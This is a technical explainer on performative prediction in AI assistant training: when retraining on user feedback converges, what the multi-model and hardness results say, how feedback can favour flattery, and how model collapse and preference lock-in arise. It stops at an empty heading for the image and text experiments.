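Greedy deployment works well when users barely react to the model. As ε approaches γ/L, the effective curvature holding the model in place, γ − εL, shrinks to zero, and noise in individual reactions does more harm. In simulations, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that lazy deployment handled strong reactions better than greedy deployment, even in the bank simulation at ε = 100, about 10,000 times the limit.

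Assistants are mostly at the lazy end, with developers collecting many user reactions between releases. Even Cursor collects hours of reactions for each release, and the developer of a large product can collect a million reactions much more easily than it can release 10,000 versions.

A company sees only a sample of the data that a version would bring about. When each round's sample is limited, Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence only for ε below half of γ/L. The model then ends up near the stable point rather than exactly on it, and can keep changing slightly from version to version.

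### Users who remember earlier versions

So far the data have depended only on the version now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on the previous round's data as well. A unit of change in either the model or the old data may now move the new data by up to ε. Retraining converges if

ε(1 + L/γ) < 1

When γ equals L, this lowers the limit from 1 to one half. One of their examples shows why, and it carries over to the agreeable assistant if the average taste in each round is

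1 + ε × last round's taste + ε × current agreeableness

Each round of retraining sets the assistant's agreeableness, θ, to users' taste in the previous round, so θ(t+1) = 1 + 2εθ(t). When ε = 0.6, the multiplier 2ε is 1.2 and θ diverges. Without memory, θ would settle at 2.5 for the same ε.

The danger comes from habits that build up. If the company froze the assistant, its users' taste would keep rising for several rounds, until each extra point of agreeableness had raised it by ε/(1 − ε) points, or 1.5 in this case. A one-round test would measure an increase of only 0.6, which would make the loop look safe.

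Memory can also help a loop settle. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, only part of the population responds to each new version, and the rest carry on as before. With b = −1.2, the warmth loop's swings grew wider each round. If only half the users respond each round, the multiplier becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the loop settles almost immediately at 0.45. Here old behaviour replaces some of the new reaction, while in the agreeableness example it adds to it.

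An assistant's heaviest users might adapt to a new version within days, and occasional users only months later. Brown and colleagues proved that if each of k groups lags one round behind the next, the limit stays at γ/L but convergence takes roughly k times as long. A company could wait for everyone to catch up before retraining. In Brown and colleagues' version of the bank simulation, which had three groups, waiting reduced the number of retrainings at ε = 1 and ε = 25 but increased the total number of rounds. Retraining converged at both values, even though Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put the guaranteed limit for the original simulator at about 0.01.

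### Neural networks

An assistant is a neural network, and its loss is generally not convex in its weights. Swapping two of the network's internal units, along with their connections, changes the weights but gives exactly the same answers. Many sets of weights therefore fit equally well, with worse ones in between.

Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this problem by measuring everything in predictions. Users react to what a model outputs, after all, and have no idea what its weights are. The loss then needs to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is. Retraining converges to a single set of predictions if

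√(Cε) × M/γ < 1

where M is the steepest slope of the loss as the prediction changes, and C limits how much rarer any kind of input can become once a model is in use. This exact result requires that whenever two models are available, a model whose predictions are a blend of theirs is available too. Networks of a fixed size usually don't have this property. For them, Mofakhami and colleagues prove, using squared error and a limit half as large, that retraining ends up near a stable model. It gets closer the better the network can approximate the ideal predictions. Their simulated bank used a small network with six hidden units, and it settled under the settings that the theorem covers.

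The guarantee requires a much stricter measure of how far the data move. The χ² divergence compares how probable each piece of data is under two models, and it is infinite if one of them brings about data that the other never would. If a new assistant leads people to ask for something nobody ever asked the old one, ε is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. The earth mover's distance is less strict, but Mofakhami and colleagues show that with it retraining can alternate between two networks forever, however small ε is.

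### Several assistants at once

Many people use more than one assistant, so the tastes they pick up from one can affect how they rate another. Suppose each extra point of warmth in an assistant adds 0.5 points to its own next version and 0.6 to its rival's. Each assistant would settle if it were the only one people used. But if two assistants share users and each starts one point above its fixed point, their next versions will be 1.1 points above, and the distance will keep growing with each retraining.

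*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a general condition for such systems to converge. It uses a *reflexivity matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is the most that a change in model j can move model i's best fit. Retraining all the models side by side converges to a single equilibrium if the matrix's *spectral radius* is below 1. The spectral radius is the factor by which each multiplication by the matrix enlarges or shrinks deviations in the long run. In the example above, the spectral radius is 1.1.

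Whether retraining settles depends on the pattern of influence between assistants as well as its strength. If a popular assistant shapes what people expect from a small one but not the other way round, the spectral radius stays at 0.5 however strong this influence is. The small assistant may swing widely at first but then settles. Earlier conditions did not account for the pattern because they combined all the influences into one number. For nine assistants in a ring, each influenced only by one neighbour with a strength of 0.5, that number is 1.5, which is too high to guarantee that they settle, while the spectral radius is 0.5.

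For spectral radii above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro constructed systems with two possible equilibria far apart and enough noise to hide which is the real one. Every learner in such a system accumulates losses in proportion to time, even if the learners pool all their observations. This lasts longer the closer the spectral radius is to 1. Other systems with a spectral radius above 1 may still be learnable.

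Whether retraining settles down also depends on the size of the updates. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, studied several learners that predict the same outcome. They proved that cautious updates can lead to a stable and optimal state, whereas more aggressive ones can produce chaos in the mathematical sense. The models then neither settle nor fall into a repeating cycle, and two sequences of versions can repeatedly come very close together and separate again. A group of companies could therefore destabilise a loop by making their updates too large, even if their users reacted no more strongly than before.

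### Finding a stable model when retraining fails

A stable model can exist well above the limit. Perdomo and colleagues proved that one exists whenever the loss is convex and continuous, the parameters are bounded and ε is finite. Retraining may not reach it. In the warmth example with b = 1.2, retraining did not reach the fixed point of −5, although anyone who knew a and b could have calculated that point directly.

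Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εL/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. Anagnostides and colleagues think an efficient algorithm for that is unlikely. The problem can be this hard even when the loss is squared distance and the data respond linearly to the model. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, each confined to a range, and having to search for which ones end up at their limits.

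Finding a stable model goes from easy to hard abruptly as εL/γ rises above 1. Suppose a company will accept a model that is stable to within an error of p. If εL/γ exceeds 1 by no more than roughly p⁴, an algorithm can find such a model quickly even when p is tiny. If the excess is roughly p, another algorithm can find one in time that grows as a power of 1/p. Once the excess reaches about 68p, the problem is PPAD-hard.

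Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on assumptions about which problems are hard. If a company can learn about its users only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining on their reactions would produce, the number of tries it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the worst case. An assistant has billions of parameters, but its users may not behave like the worst case.

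Stability is easier to achieve if the company doesn't require a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. According to Mahrous and Di Pietro's summary, standard online learning methods approximately achieve this as long as the loss is bounded, even if users' reactions change abruptly or depend on every version they have used. This is a weaker kind of settling, because an assistant could meet the definition while changing forever.

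### Checking the assumptions against an assistant

| Assumption | Does it hold for an assistant? | Could the company measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex loss | Not in the weights; sometimes in scores or probabilities | Yes, in scores or probabilities |
| Smooth loss | Plausibly, for standard losses | Only after choosing a distance between conversations |
| ε below γ/L | Unknown | It could find a lower bound for ε |
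| Users have no memory | No | In part, with long tests |
| No other model affects the data | No | In part, by surveying people who use rivals |
| Exact refitting to the same loss every round | No | Yes, from its own records |

The first row differs between the two stages of training. For the reward model, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the gap between two scores, with a curvature of P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer. The curvature is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when P is 0.99. As the reward model's predictions become more confident, the curvature falls, and so does the sensitivity that the theorem tolerates.

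The average reward is linear in the policy's answer probabilities, as in the first of Perdomo and colleagues' failing loops. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy adds the missing curvature, and a larger τ adds more. But training adjusts the model's weights, and neither calculation carries over to them.

Sensitivity is the hardest to estimate. An A/B test can show how far the data from two versions differ, and dividing this by the difference between the versions gives one value. But ε is the largest such value over all possible pairs of versions, so tests can only give a lower bound. The result also depends on how the company measures the distance between two conversations, which has no natural unit. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a population follows a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is.

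A company could therefore discover that the guarantee doesn't apply to its assistant, but it could hardly prove that it does. Falling outside the guarantee is not evidence of drift, since the assistant with the changing length and the simulated bank both settled with ε far above the limit. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the same warning about their own condition, saying that a spectral radius above 1 does not by itself show instability.

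A company could test for convergence more directly by putting the same few thousand questions to every version and measuring how much the answers differ from the previous version's. If the company changed nothing else and these differences shrank by a roughly constant factor each round, the loop would be behaving like a contraction, at least in the region it had reached. Steady ratings would be weaker evidence, because in all but the strongest setting of Brown and colleagues' simulation, the bank's accuracy levelled off long before its model stopped changing.

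## What if the model's influence on users is strong?

Once the model's influence exceeds the limit, retraining may diverge, and a stable model may be computationally hard to find. Hardt assumes a specific form for users' reactions. Under that assumption, retraining still ends up ranking answers by quality when nine tenths of a rating reflects the model's influence and one tenth reflects quality.

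### How a weak signal wins

Take a reward model that predicts ratings, and write f(x) for the score it gives an answer x. Once the company has deployed these scores, users' average rating of the answer is

αf*(x) + b·f(x)

The stable signal f* is now a score for every possible answer, and α is its strength. The second term is the model's influence. Users rate an answer b points higher for each point the model predicts, perhaps because the assistant gives highly scored answers more often and people get used to them.

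The company then fits new scores by minimising the average squared error plus a penalty δ on large predictions. For an answer with an average rating of m, predicting p costs (p − m)² + δp², plus a constant for the spread of ratings. The slope, 2(p − m) + 2δp, is zero at p = m/(1 + δ). Putting in users' average rating for m gives

f(t+1) = (αf* + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ)

The fixed point is αf*/(1 + δ − b), and each round multiplies the distance to it by b/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore converges for any nonzero α, however small, when |b| is below 1 + δ.

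The table follows two answers with α = 0.1. The sound answer has a stable signal of 1 but starts with a score of 0. The poor answer has a stable signal of 0, but the first model wrongly scores it 1.

| Round | b = 0.9, δ = 0: sound / poor | b = 1.2, δ = 0: sound / poor | b = 1.2, δ = 0.5: sound / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 10 | 0.65 / 0.35 | 2.60 / 6.19 | 0.30 / 0.11 |
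| 20 | 0.88 / 0.12 | 18.7 / 38.3 | 0.33 / 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 4,550 / 9,100 | 0.33 / 0.00 |

With b = 0.9, the sound answer overtakes the poor one in round 7. With b = 1.2 and no penalty, both scores grow without limit, and the poor answer's score stays about twice as high as the sound answer's, so the first model's mistake is never corrected. Adding a penalty of 0.5 makes the loop converge with the sound answer ranked above the poor one.

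For b = 0.9, the convergence theorem for weak influence already guarantees that retraining settles. Hardt also shows where it settles, and that the result holds however much deployment changes the mix of answers people see. The calculation treats each answer separately, so it doesn't matter if one becomes a thousand times more common than another. But every answer must still appear sometimes, and an assistant could easily break this condition in practice. Training makes low-scoring answers rare, so a company with a limited number of ratings may get none for them.

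The same rule covers thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices if the influence acts on the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a thumbs-up to the chance of none. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another are the difference between their scores. Hardt proves that refitting then follows the same recursion, though the division by 1 + δ applies only to squared error.

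Ratings can also respond to the scores of other answers. For example, praise in one conversation can make people expect it in the next. Retraining then converges from any starting point if the spectral radius of the matrix of these influences is below 1 + δ. If the stable signal and the feedback follow a yearly cycle, such as one driven by exam season and holidays, a contracting loop also settles into a yearly cycle.

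### Keeping only the direction

The poor answer stayed ahead at b = 1.2 because the scores grew while the stable signal added the same 0.1 every round, so the signal mattered less and less. Hardt's second remedy is to rescale all the scores to a fixed overall size before each deployment. If z(t) is the rescaled model, retraining gives

f(t+1) = αf* + b·z(t)

The influence term now has the same size every round, so the signal keeps turning the model towards f*. With f* also scaled to size 1, Hardt proves that each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(α + b), where φ is the angle between z and f*. This bound holds for any positive b and any starting model except the exact opposite of f*. The guaranteed rate can be slow. With α = 0.1, tan(φ/2) is guaranteed to halve about every nine rounds for b = 1.2 and every 70 rounds for b = 10.

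Rescaling preserves how answers compare with each other, but not how good each one is. That is enough to rank answers, but the size of the scores also matters when training an assistant on them. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving τ, the weight on staying close to the reference policy. If the reward model's scores kept growing, each version of the assistant would therefore move further from the reference policy, even if the ranking never changed.

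### Estimating the feedback strength

Under Hardt's assumptions, three consecutive models reveal b, because the influence of one change determines the size of the next:

b = (1 + δ) × (second change in score) / (first change in score)

In the right-hand column of the table, the sound answer's score goes from 0 to 0.067 and then to 0.12. The changes are 0.067 and 0.053, so their ratio is 0.8, and multiplying that ratio by 1.5 gives 1.2. The stable signal can also be calculated from the same three models, so a company could stop after two rounds of retraining and calculate the rest, even if the loop is diverging.

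Hardt uses the estimate to go directly to the model that is stable without a penalty. That would be a mistake at b = 1.2, because this model is −0.5f* and ranks the answers in reverse order. To rank them correctly, a company would have to use the recovered signal itself.

Changes in the outside world can also distort the estimate. If the sound answer's stable part rises from 0.1 to 0.13 between the two rounds, the second change becomes 0.073 and the estimate of b rises to 1.65. Hardt acknowledges that successive changes no longer isolate b when the signal or the feedback varies over time.

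An A/B test could solve part of this problem if the company retrained each version on its own group's ratings. Outside events would cancel out when the company subtracted one new model from the other, and the result would be the difference between the old models multiplied by b/(1 + δ). Like any short test, this one would miss slow changes in users' habits. It would also need many ratings, since noise could hide a small difference between versions.

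### Stable does not mean good

Hardt's proof doesn't require the stable signal to measure accuracy or usefulness. If people have always liked hearing that their business plan is brilliant, they will reward flattery from any assistant, and retraining will produce an assistant that flatters them. In the paper's watch-time example, the signal "might represent" a video's quality, but it could equally represent how lurid the thumbnail is.

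Even if users' stable preferences favour accuracy, retraining can still put flattery first when the two qualities get different amounts of feedback. Writing s(x) for the stable part of an answer's rating and b(x) for its own feedback strength, the fixed point becomes

s(x) / (1 + δ − b(x))

Suppose an accurate answer has a stable part of 1 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while a flattering one has a stable part of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.6, because users who get more praise come to expect it. These figures are an illustration computed from Hardt's formula and don't come from any product.

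| Penalty δ | Accurate answer | Flattering answer | Which ranks first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | Flattering |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.57 | Flattering |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | Accurate |

Both feedback strengths are well below 1, so retraining converges quickly and reliably, but it puts the answers in the wrong order. The order becomes correct once the penalty δ exceeds 1.2. With a very large penalty, the feedback hardly matters and the scores line up with the stable parts. But a larger penalty also makes the scores smaller and closer together. At δ = 2, the accurate answer leads by 7%, compared with 25% in the stable parts, so a little noise could reverse the order again.

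Rescaling the scores doesn't fix this example. If their squares have to add up to 1, the scores settle at about 0.67 for the accurate answer and 0.74 for the flattering one. Hardt's guarantee for uneven feedback doesn't apply here because the influence changes the direction of the stable signal.

A heavier penalty restores the ranking set by the stable parts, even if that ranking is bad. If flattery had the larger stable part, increasing δ would eventually rank flattery first. A company could in principle estimate b(x) for each answer, as Hardt shows, and learn which qualities are self-reinforcing, but it would still have to decide which ones it wanted.

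### Penalising size or penalising change

Adding a penalty makes the loss more sharply curved, which can bring a retraining loop back within the limit of the weak-influence theorem. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can be "destructive" because it may eliminate the equilibria worth finding. In Hardt's simplest case, a penalty changes only the scale of the scores, so the warning is a minor concern if only ranking matters and a greater one if the level itself matters, as it does for an assistant's tone.

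Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, use a penalty for a different purpose, to move retraining from the stable model to the performatively optimal one. With squared error, the two models differ only if the model affects how much users' tastes vary, not just their average. Suppose the average taste for agreeableness is 1 + 0.5θ and its standard deviation is 0.5 + 0.5θ. Retraining stops at θ = 2, where the performative risk is 1.125, but the optimum is θ = 0.5, where the risk is half that. Kabra and Patel's formula gives a penalty of 1.5, which moves retraining to the optimum. To calculate the penalty, a company would have to know all four numbers that describe how users' tastes respond to the model, which Kabra and Patel concede is impractical.

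The company also probably should not want this optimum. Adapted users there want an agreeableness of 1.25 on average but get 0.5. The loss is low because their tastes vary half as much as at the stable point, which makes them easier to fit. Aiming for this optimum would again mean steering users, in this case towards more uniform tastes.

Kabra and Patel also study a penalty on the distance from the previous model, λ(θ − θ(t))², which slows the loop without moving its fixed point. The earlier warmth example shows how the two penalties differ when a = 1 and both are set to 0.5.

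| Feedback strength b | No penalty | Penalty on size | Penalty on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 2 | Settles at 1 | Settles at 2, more slowly |
| −1.2 | Widening swings around 0.45 | Settles at 0.37 | Settles at 0.45 |
| 1.2 | Diverges | Settles at 3.33 | Diverges more slowly |

A penalty on change prevents overshooting but not runaway growth. A penalty on size can prevent both, but it pulls the assistant towards whatever the company has defined as zero.

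Assistants are trained with a penalty on distance from a reference policy, and the penalty's effect depends on whether that reference changes. If the company keeps the same reference policy for every version, the penalty anchors the assistant, much like a penalty on size. If each released version becomes the new reference, the penalty only limits the size of each step, and a runaway loop can still go any distance in enough steps.

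Penalising change also reduces the noise from limited samples. Kabra and Patel prove that, with equal samples each round, the long-run average squared error of plain retraining is 1/(1 − b²) times the error from a single round of sampling, or 5.3 times for b = 0.9. If the penalty on change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the noise averages out and the model converges, but much more slowly. For b = 0.9, plain retraining halves the distance to the stable point in about seven rounds, while under the growing penalty each halving takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed.

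With squared error and equal batches, that growing penalty amounts to retraining on all the data collected so far, since each new batch counts for less. The stability result in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also covers this approach. If the loss is strongly convex and has bounded slopes, the average advantage any fixed model could have had over a random mixture of all the versions so far shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds.

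In the earlier example, the event happens only when the forecast is one half or lower. With retraining on all past outcomes, the forecasts go 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, instead of alternating between 1 and 0. They approach one half, which gives the lowest possible squared error.

This kind of stability neither requires a stable signal nor leads to one. On a warmth scale from 0 to 10 with b = 1.2, the warmth of an assistant trained on all past data would climb slowly to 10 and stay there. Its users would want even more warmth than the scale allows, so no other version would fit them better.

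### Language models trained on generated text

Assistants also influence their successors, because people publish text that assistants wrote, companies collect it from the web, and later models learn from it. Hardt treats this as the same kind of loop. The stable signal is the *reference data*, training data that the deployed model and its users did not shape, such as text people wrote without an assistant.

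Let r be the share of reference data in each round's training text, with the rest coming from the latest model. If P* is the distribution of words in the reference data and P(t) the distribution in the model's text, ideal training copies the mixture:

P(t+1) = rP* + (1 − r)P(t)

Each round multiplies the model's error by 1 − r, where r is the share of reference data in the training data. With 10% reference data, about a tenth of the original error remains after 22 rounds. The error still shrinks toward zero if the share declines over time, as long as the shares add up to infinity. A share of 1/t in round t is enough, but 1/t² is not. If the company also keeps all the old generated text, convergence becomes very slow. With 10% reference data in each addition, halving the error then means multiplying the number of rounds by about 1,000.

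This seems to contradict the well-known finding of *model collapse*, the degradation of models trained on earlier models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues identified finite samples as the main cause. A phrase with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing will probably be missing from a training text of 100,000 phrases. A model that has never seen the phrase won't write it, so the next model can't learn it either. Shumailov and colleagues proved that a simple model repeatedly retrained only on generated data, with a fixed sample size, loses possible outputs one after another until only one remains.

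Hardt assumes unlimited data, which removes this cause. With no reference data at all, the model in Hardt's formula simply stays as it is. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, put finite samples back into a simple next-word model. If R₀ is the average squared error of a first model trained on n real samples, and every later round also has n samples, the error settles at

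R₀ / (1 − (1 − r)²(n − 1)/n)

For large n, the error is about 1.3R₀ with half reference data and 5.3R₀ with 10%. With no reference data, it is nR₀, the error of a model that always writes the same word. The factor of 5.3 matches Kabra and Patel's result for b = 0.9, because the 90% share of generated text corresponds to b.

If the number of samples grows without limit and the share of reference data stays above some fixed level, the error goes to zero. The error also goes to zero if the share shrinks slowly, in Hardt's sense, and the number of samples grows fast enough. Keeping old data without adding fresh reference data limits the damage, but the models can't keep improving. The main point of the theory matches a small test by Bakshi and Chakraborty, in which a GPT-2-style model collapsed when trained only on generated film plots, but not when they kept the old data or added fresh plots.

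Shumailov and colleagues had found something similar with OPT-125m, a small language model that they fine-tuned on text from Wikipedia. They measured *perplexity*, roughly how poorly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Repeated training on generated text alone raised the score by 20 to 28 points, but performance degraded only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round.

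Researchers still disagree about how much reference data is enough. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that even a small fraction of generated data does lasting harm, no matter how large the training set is. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that small, fixed proportions of real data are not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed.

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to an error that grows without limit. An error that settles at 5.3R₀ is a collapse under the first of these two definitions but not the second. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most catastrophic predictions assume that companies discard all their real data after each round, which companies don't do, and they take the loss of rare content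 more seriously. For an assistant, that loss could mean getting worse at minority dialects or unusual legal questions while its average performance holds up. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) notes that there is little large-scale evidence from practice, especially for models that still train on plenty of natural text.

Some reference data may not protect a model that also learns from a worse one. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study groups of models that train on one another's output. In one example, the first model trains only on its own text, and the second trains on that text and data from a stable source. Both collapse, because the first model's errors keep growing and the second learns from them. A company that mixed a rival's output into its training data would therefore depend on the source of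 the rival's training data.

All these results treat human writing as fixed. Bakshi and Chakraborty point out that people may pick up the language of the models they use. New human text would then no longer be pure reference data. If a tenth of the training text came from people and half of that echoed the assistant, the real value of r would be 5%. In Hardt's model, about a third of the original error would then remain after 22 rounds, instead of a tenth.

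## What happens when users' preferences move with the model?

People share the generated text and images they like and discard the rest, so the outputs that end up in training data are rarely a random sample. The image generator Midjourney produces four pictures for each request, and users enlarge the one they want. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. If those users also come to like whatever the model keeps showing them, their tastes and the model's outputs will change together.

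### Selection by users whose tastes stay fixed

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what repeated selection leads to if users' preferences never change. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. The user picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r(x) is its score. With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.

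Suppose 30% of an assistant's answers are chatty and the rest are brief, and users who see one of each pick the chatty one 60% of the time. If users choose between two random answers, both are chatty in 9% of cases and exactly one is in 42%, so users pick a chatty answer 9% + 0.6 × 42%, or 34%, of the time. The next model then gives 34% chatty answers, and the one after that gives 39%. In the long run nearly all answers are chatty, even though users still pick the brief answer 40% of the time when they see one of each.

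Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^{r(x)}, where r(x) is the score of output x, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The average therefore stops rising only when every output the model still produces has the highest score available at the start. Outputs that tie for the top score keep their original proportions, so variety survives where users are indifferent between them. Otherwise, the retraining loop ends in a *degenerate equilibrium*, a fixed point at which variety has collapsed or errors have become permanent.

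This process closely resembles how assistants are usually trained. With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r(x) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t rounds the multiplier is e^(t·r(x)). Ordinary training on a reward model gives exactly this result if τ, the weight on staying close to the reference policy, is 1/t. Ten rounds of selection have the same effect as one training run with τ = 0.1.

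Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. An image classifier scored pictures in place of users. When the scores measured how much a picture looked like an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes over ten rounds. In a second test, the scores measured how confidently the classifier recognised any class. The mix of classes still became more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When selected pictures made up only a third of the training data and real photos made up the rest, the classes stayed roughly even and the scores still rose.

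The *curated share*, η, is the fraction of training data made of model outputs that users selected; the rest is reference data. Selection from K candidates can make an output at most K times as common, so drift has a ceiling only when η is below 1/K. With four candidates and a curated share of 10%, an output can become at most 1.5 times as common as it is in the reference data, provided the first model matched those data. This ceiling holds whatever users prefer, even if their preferences change.

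Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that the loop also settles when η is below 1/K, at a single mix of outputs that doesn't depend on the first model. Each round multiplies the distance to that mix by at most Kη. For finite K, it is not known whether the loop always settles above 1/K. In the limit of infinitely many candidates, any positive amount of reference data is enough for the loop to settle, as long as the data includes some of the best-liked outputs.

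Zhao and colleagues also examined the effect of small errors in the scores. Without reference data, a tiny error can change the result completely. If users pick the chatty answer 51% of the time, the loop ends with only chatty answers, and at 49% it ends with only brief ones. With four candidates and a curated share of 10%, however, changing every score by up to 0.1 moves at most 1.7% of the model's probability, no matter how many rounds follow.

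### How tastes and outputs move together

In these results, users' tastes are fixed apart from random variation. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let those tastes change too in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. Each round of their model has three steps.

1. **Choice.** Every output x has a list of features φ(x), such as how chatty or how technical it is. The users together have one list of preferences w over the same features. The score r(x) measures how well the two lists match, on a scale from −1 to 1. Users pick x with a probability proportional to e^(κ·r(x)), where the *choice sharpness* κ determines how consistently they pick the better match. (Wei and colleagues write τ for κ.)
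2. **Reweighting.** If H(x) is the factor by which selection makes x more or less common, the next model produces x with probability

   p(t+1)(x) = (1 − η)·p_ref(x) + η·p(t)(x)·H(x)

   where p_ref is the distribution of the reference data.
3. **Drift.** Users' preferences move part of the way towards the average features of what the new model produces:

   w(t+1) = (1 − β)·w(t) + β·(average φ under p(t+1))

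The adaptation rate β is between 0 and 1. At 0.01, preferences move a hundredth of the way toward the new model's output each round, and at 1 they match it immediately. Because β is never negative, familiarity can't make people like something less, so this setup excludes users who grow tired of chattiness, as in the earlier example with negative feedback.

The table shows how drift can change the mix of brief and chatty answers. It gives the share of chatty answers after ten rounds, when users choose between two answers at a time, κ is 2 and β is 0.5. Users initially pick the chatty answer 60% of the time. In the last column, half of the training data are reference data, split evenly between the two styles.

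| Chatty answers at the start | Tastes fixed, no reference data | Tastes drift, no reference data | Tastes drift, half reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 99% | 51% |
| 30% | 76% | 0.1% | 50% |

If users' tastes stay fixed, the assistant moves towards chatty answers from either starting point, which is what users wanted at the outset. If their tastes drift, the assistant that starts with 30% chatty answers ends up almost entirely brief. The mostly brief answers in the first round are enough to turn its users' mild preference for chattiness into a mild preference for brevity. Their choices then make the model briefer, which strengthens the new preference.

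### Lock-in by early advantage

When the curated share is 100%, any one output can be an equilibrium. If the model produces only x and users' preferences already match the features of x, there is no other output to select and preferences stop changing. A model with a thousand distinct outputs therefore has at least a thousand possible equilibria. The equations contain no measure of quality, so an output can become the only one produced because it was common early on, even if everyone would have been happier with another. Users' beliefs might become fixed through a similar process.

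Wei and colleagues proved that an output with a large enough lead will take over, but their proof requires a very large lead. If the features of different outputs don't overlap at all, their proof applies only if the output already makes up more than 87.5% of what the model produces and users' preferences already nearly match it. In the table, an even split and a mild preference were enough. The theorem establishes that each of these end points attracts nearby starting points, but not what share of all starting points lead to each one.

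Two outputs with identical features can coexist indefinitely because users always score them the same. An assistant could therefore keep many wordings of the same flattering answer while losing every other kind of answer. Counting distinct sentences would be a poor test for this kind of lock-in.

*NOVA* (2026) proves a related theorem about AI systems that search for new knowledge. Retraining such a system only on accepted results can make it stop proposing an idea that it originally had some chance of finding. If retraining stays anchored to a fixed base distribution, that chance doesn't disappear.

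Lock-in also depends on how these models represent disagreement among users. Wei and colleagues give the whole population a single list of preferences. Zhao and colleagues allow for differences, but they draw the variation separately for each candidate, as if a different person judged each one. Suppose instead that half the users always pick a chatty answer when they see one and the other half always pick a brief one. If everyone chooses among four candidates and the curated share is 100%, a style that makes up 10% of outputs rises to 17% in the next round, then to 27%, and eventually to 50%. Firm disagreement would therefore protect variety without any reference data. The protection would weaken if both groups' preferences drifted towards the average output. It would disappear if a company pooled everyone's choices into one reward model, because both styles would then get the same score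 and nothing would help the rarer one recover.

### One equilibrium with enough reference data

In every round, reference data restore what selection has removed. Wei and colleagues proved that when the curated share of the training data is small enough, the loop converges geometrically to a unique equilibrium, whatever the initial model and user preferences.

The proof follows a small change in the model's outputs through one round. The change alters the candidates from which users choose, and this can multiply its size by at most L_p. It also alters users' preferences and, through them, later selections, which adds at most 2L_w in the long run. Since only the curated share η of the training data passes through selection, the loop contracts if

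η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

with L_p = 2e^(2κ)(2 + e^(2κ)) and L_w = 2κe^(4κ). The adaptation rate β doesn't appear in this condition. Slow drift delays the outcome, but at an equilibrium users have fully adapted however long it took them.

Both constants grow extremely fast as choices become sharper. The third column of the next table gives the resulting limit on the curated share. The last column gives the true limit for the two answer styles when users choose between two candidates and the reference data are evenly split. Solving Wei and colleagues' equations directly for that case shows that there is a single equilibrium as long as η is at most 1/(1 + κ/4).

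| Sharpness κ | How often a user devoted to one style picks it over the other | Curated share must be below, according to the proof | True limit in the two-style example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% | Any share below 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.28% | 80% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.003% | 67% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00000001% | 44% |

The proof can require much more reference data than the loop needs. In the first row, sharpness is 0, so users pick at random and selection changes nothing. The loop therefore converges with any amount of reference data, but the proof requires 83%. At higher sharpness, the proof assumes that the outputs, scores and preferences are all at their most sensitive at once, which need not be true in any single example. When preferences are fixed, Zhao and colleagues' limit of 1/K on the curated share is far milder because it doesn't depend on sharpness. With two candidates, it allows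 a curated share of up to 50%.

The guarantee therefore shows that some amount of reference data is enough to prevent lock-in, but its formula is almost useless for working out how much. As with the earlier limit on sensitivity, a loop outside this limit may still settle. But too little reference data can fail to prevent lock-in. At a sharpness of 2 with only 10% reference data, the two-style example again has two stable end points, one with 93% chatty answers and one with 7%.

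### The image and text experiments

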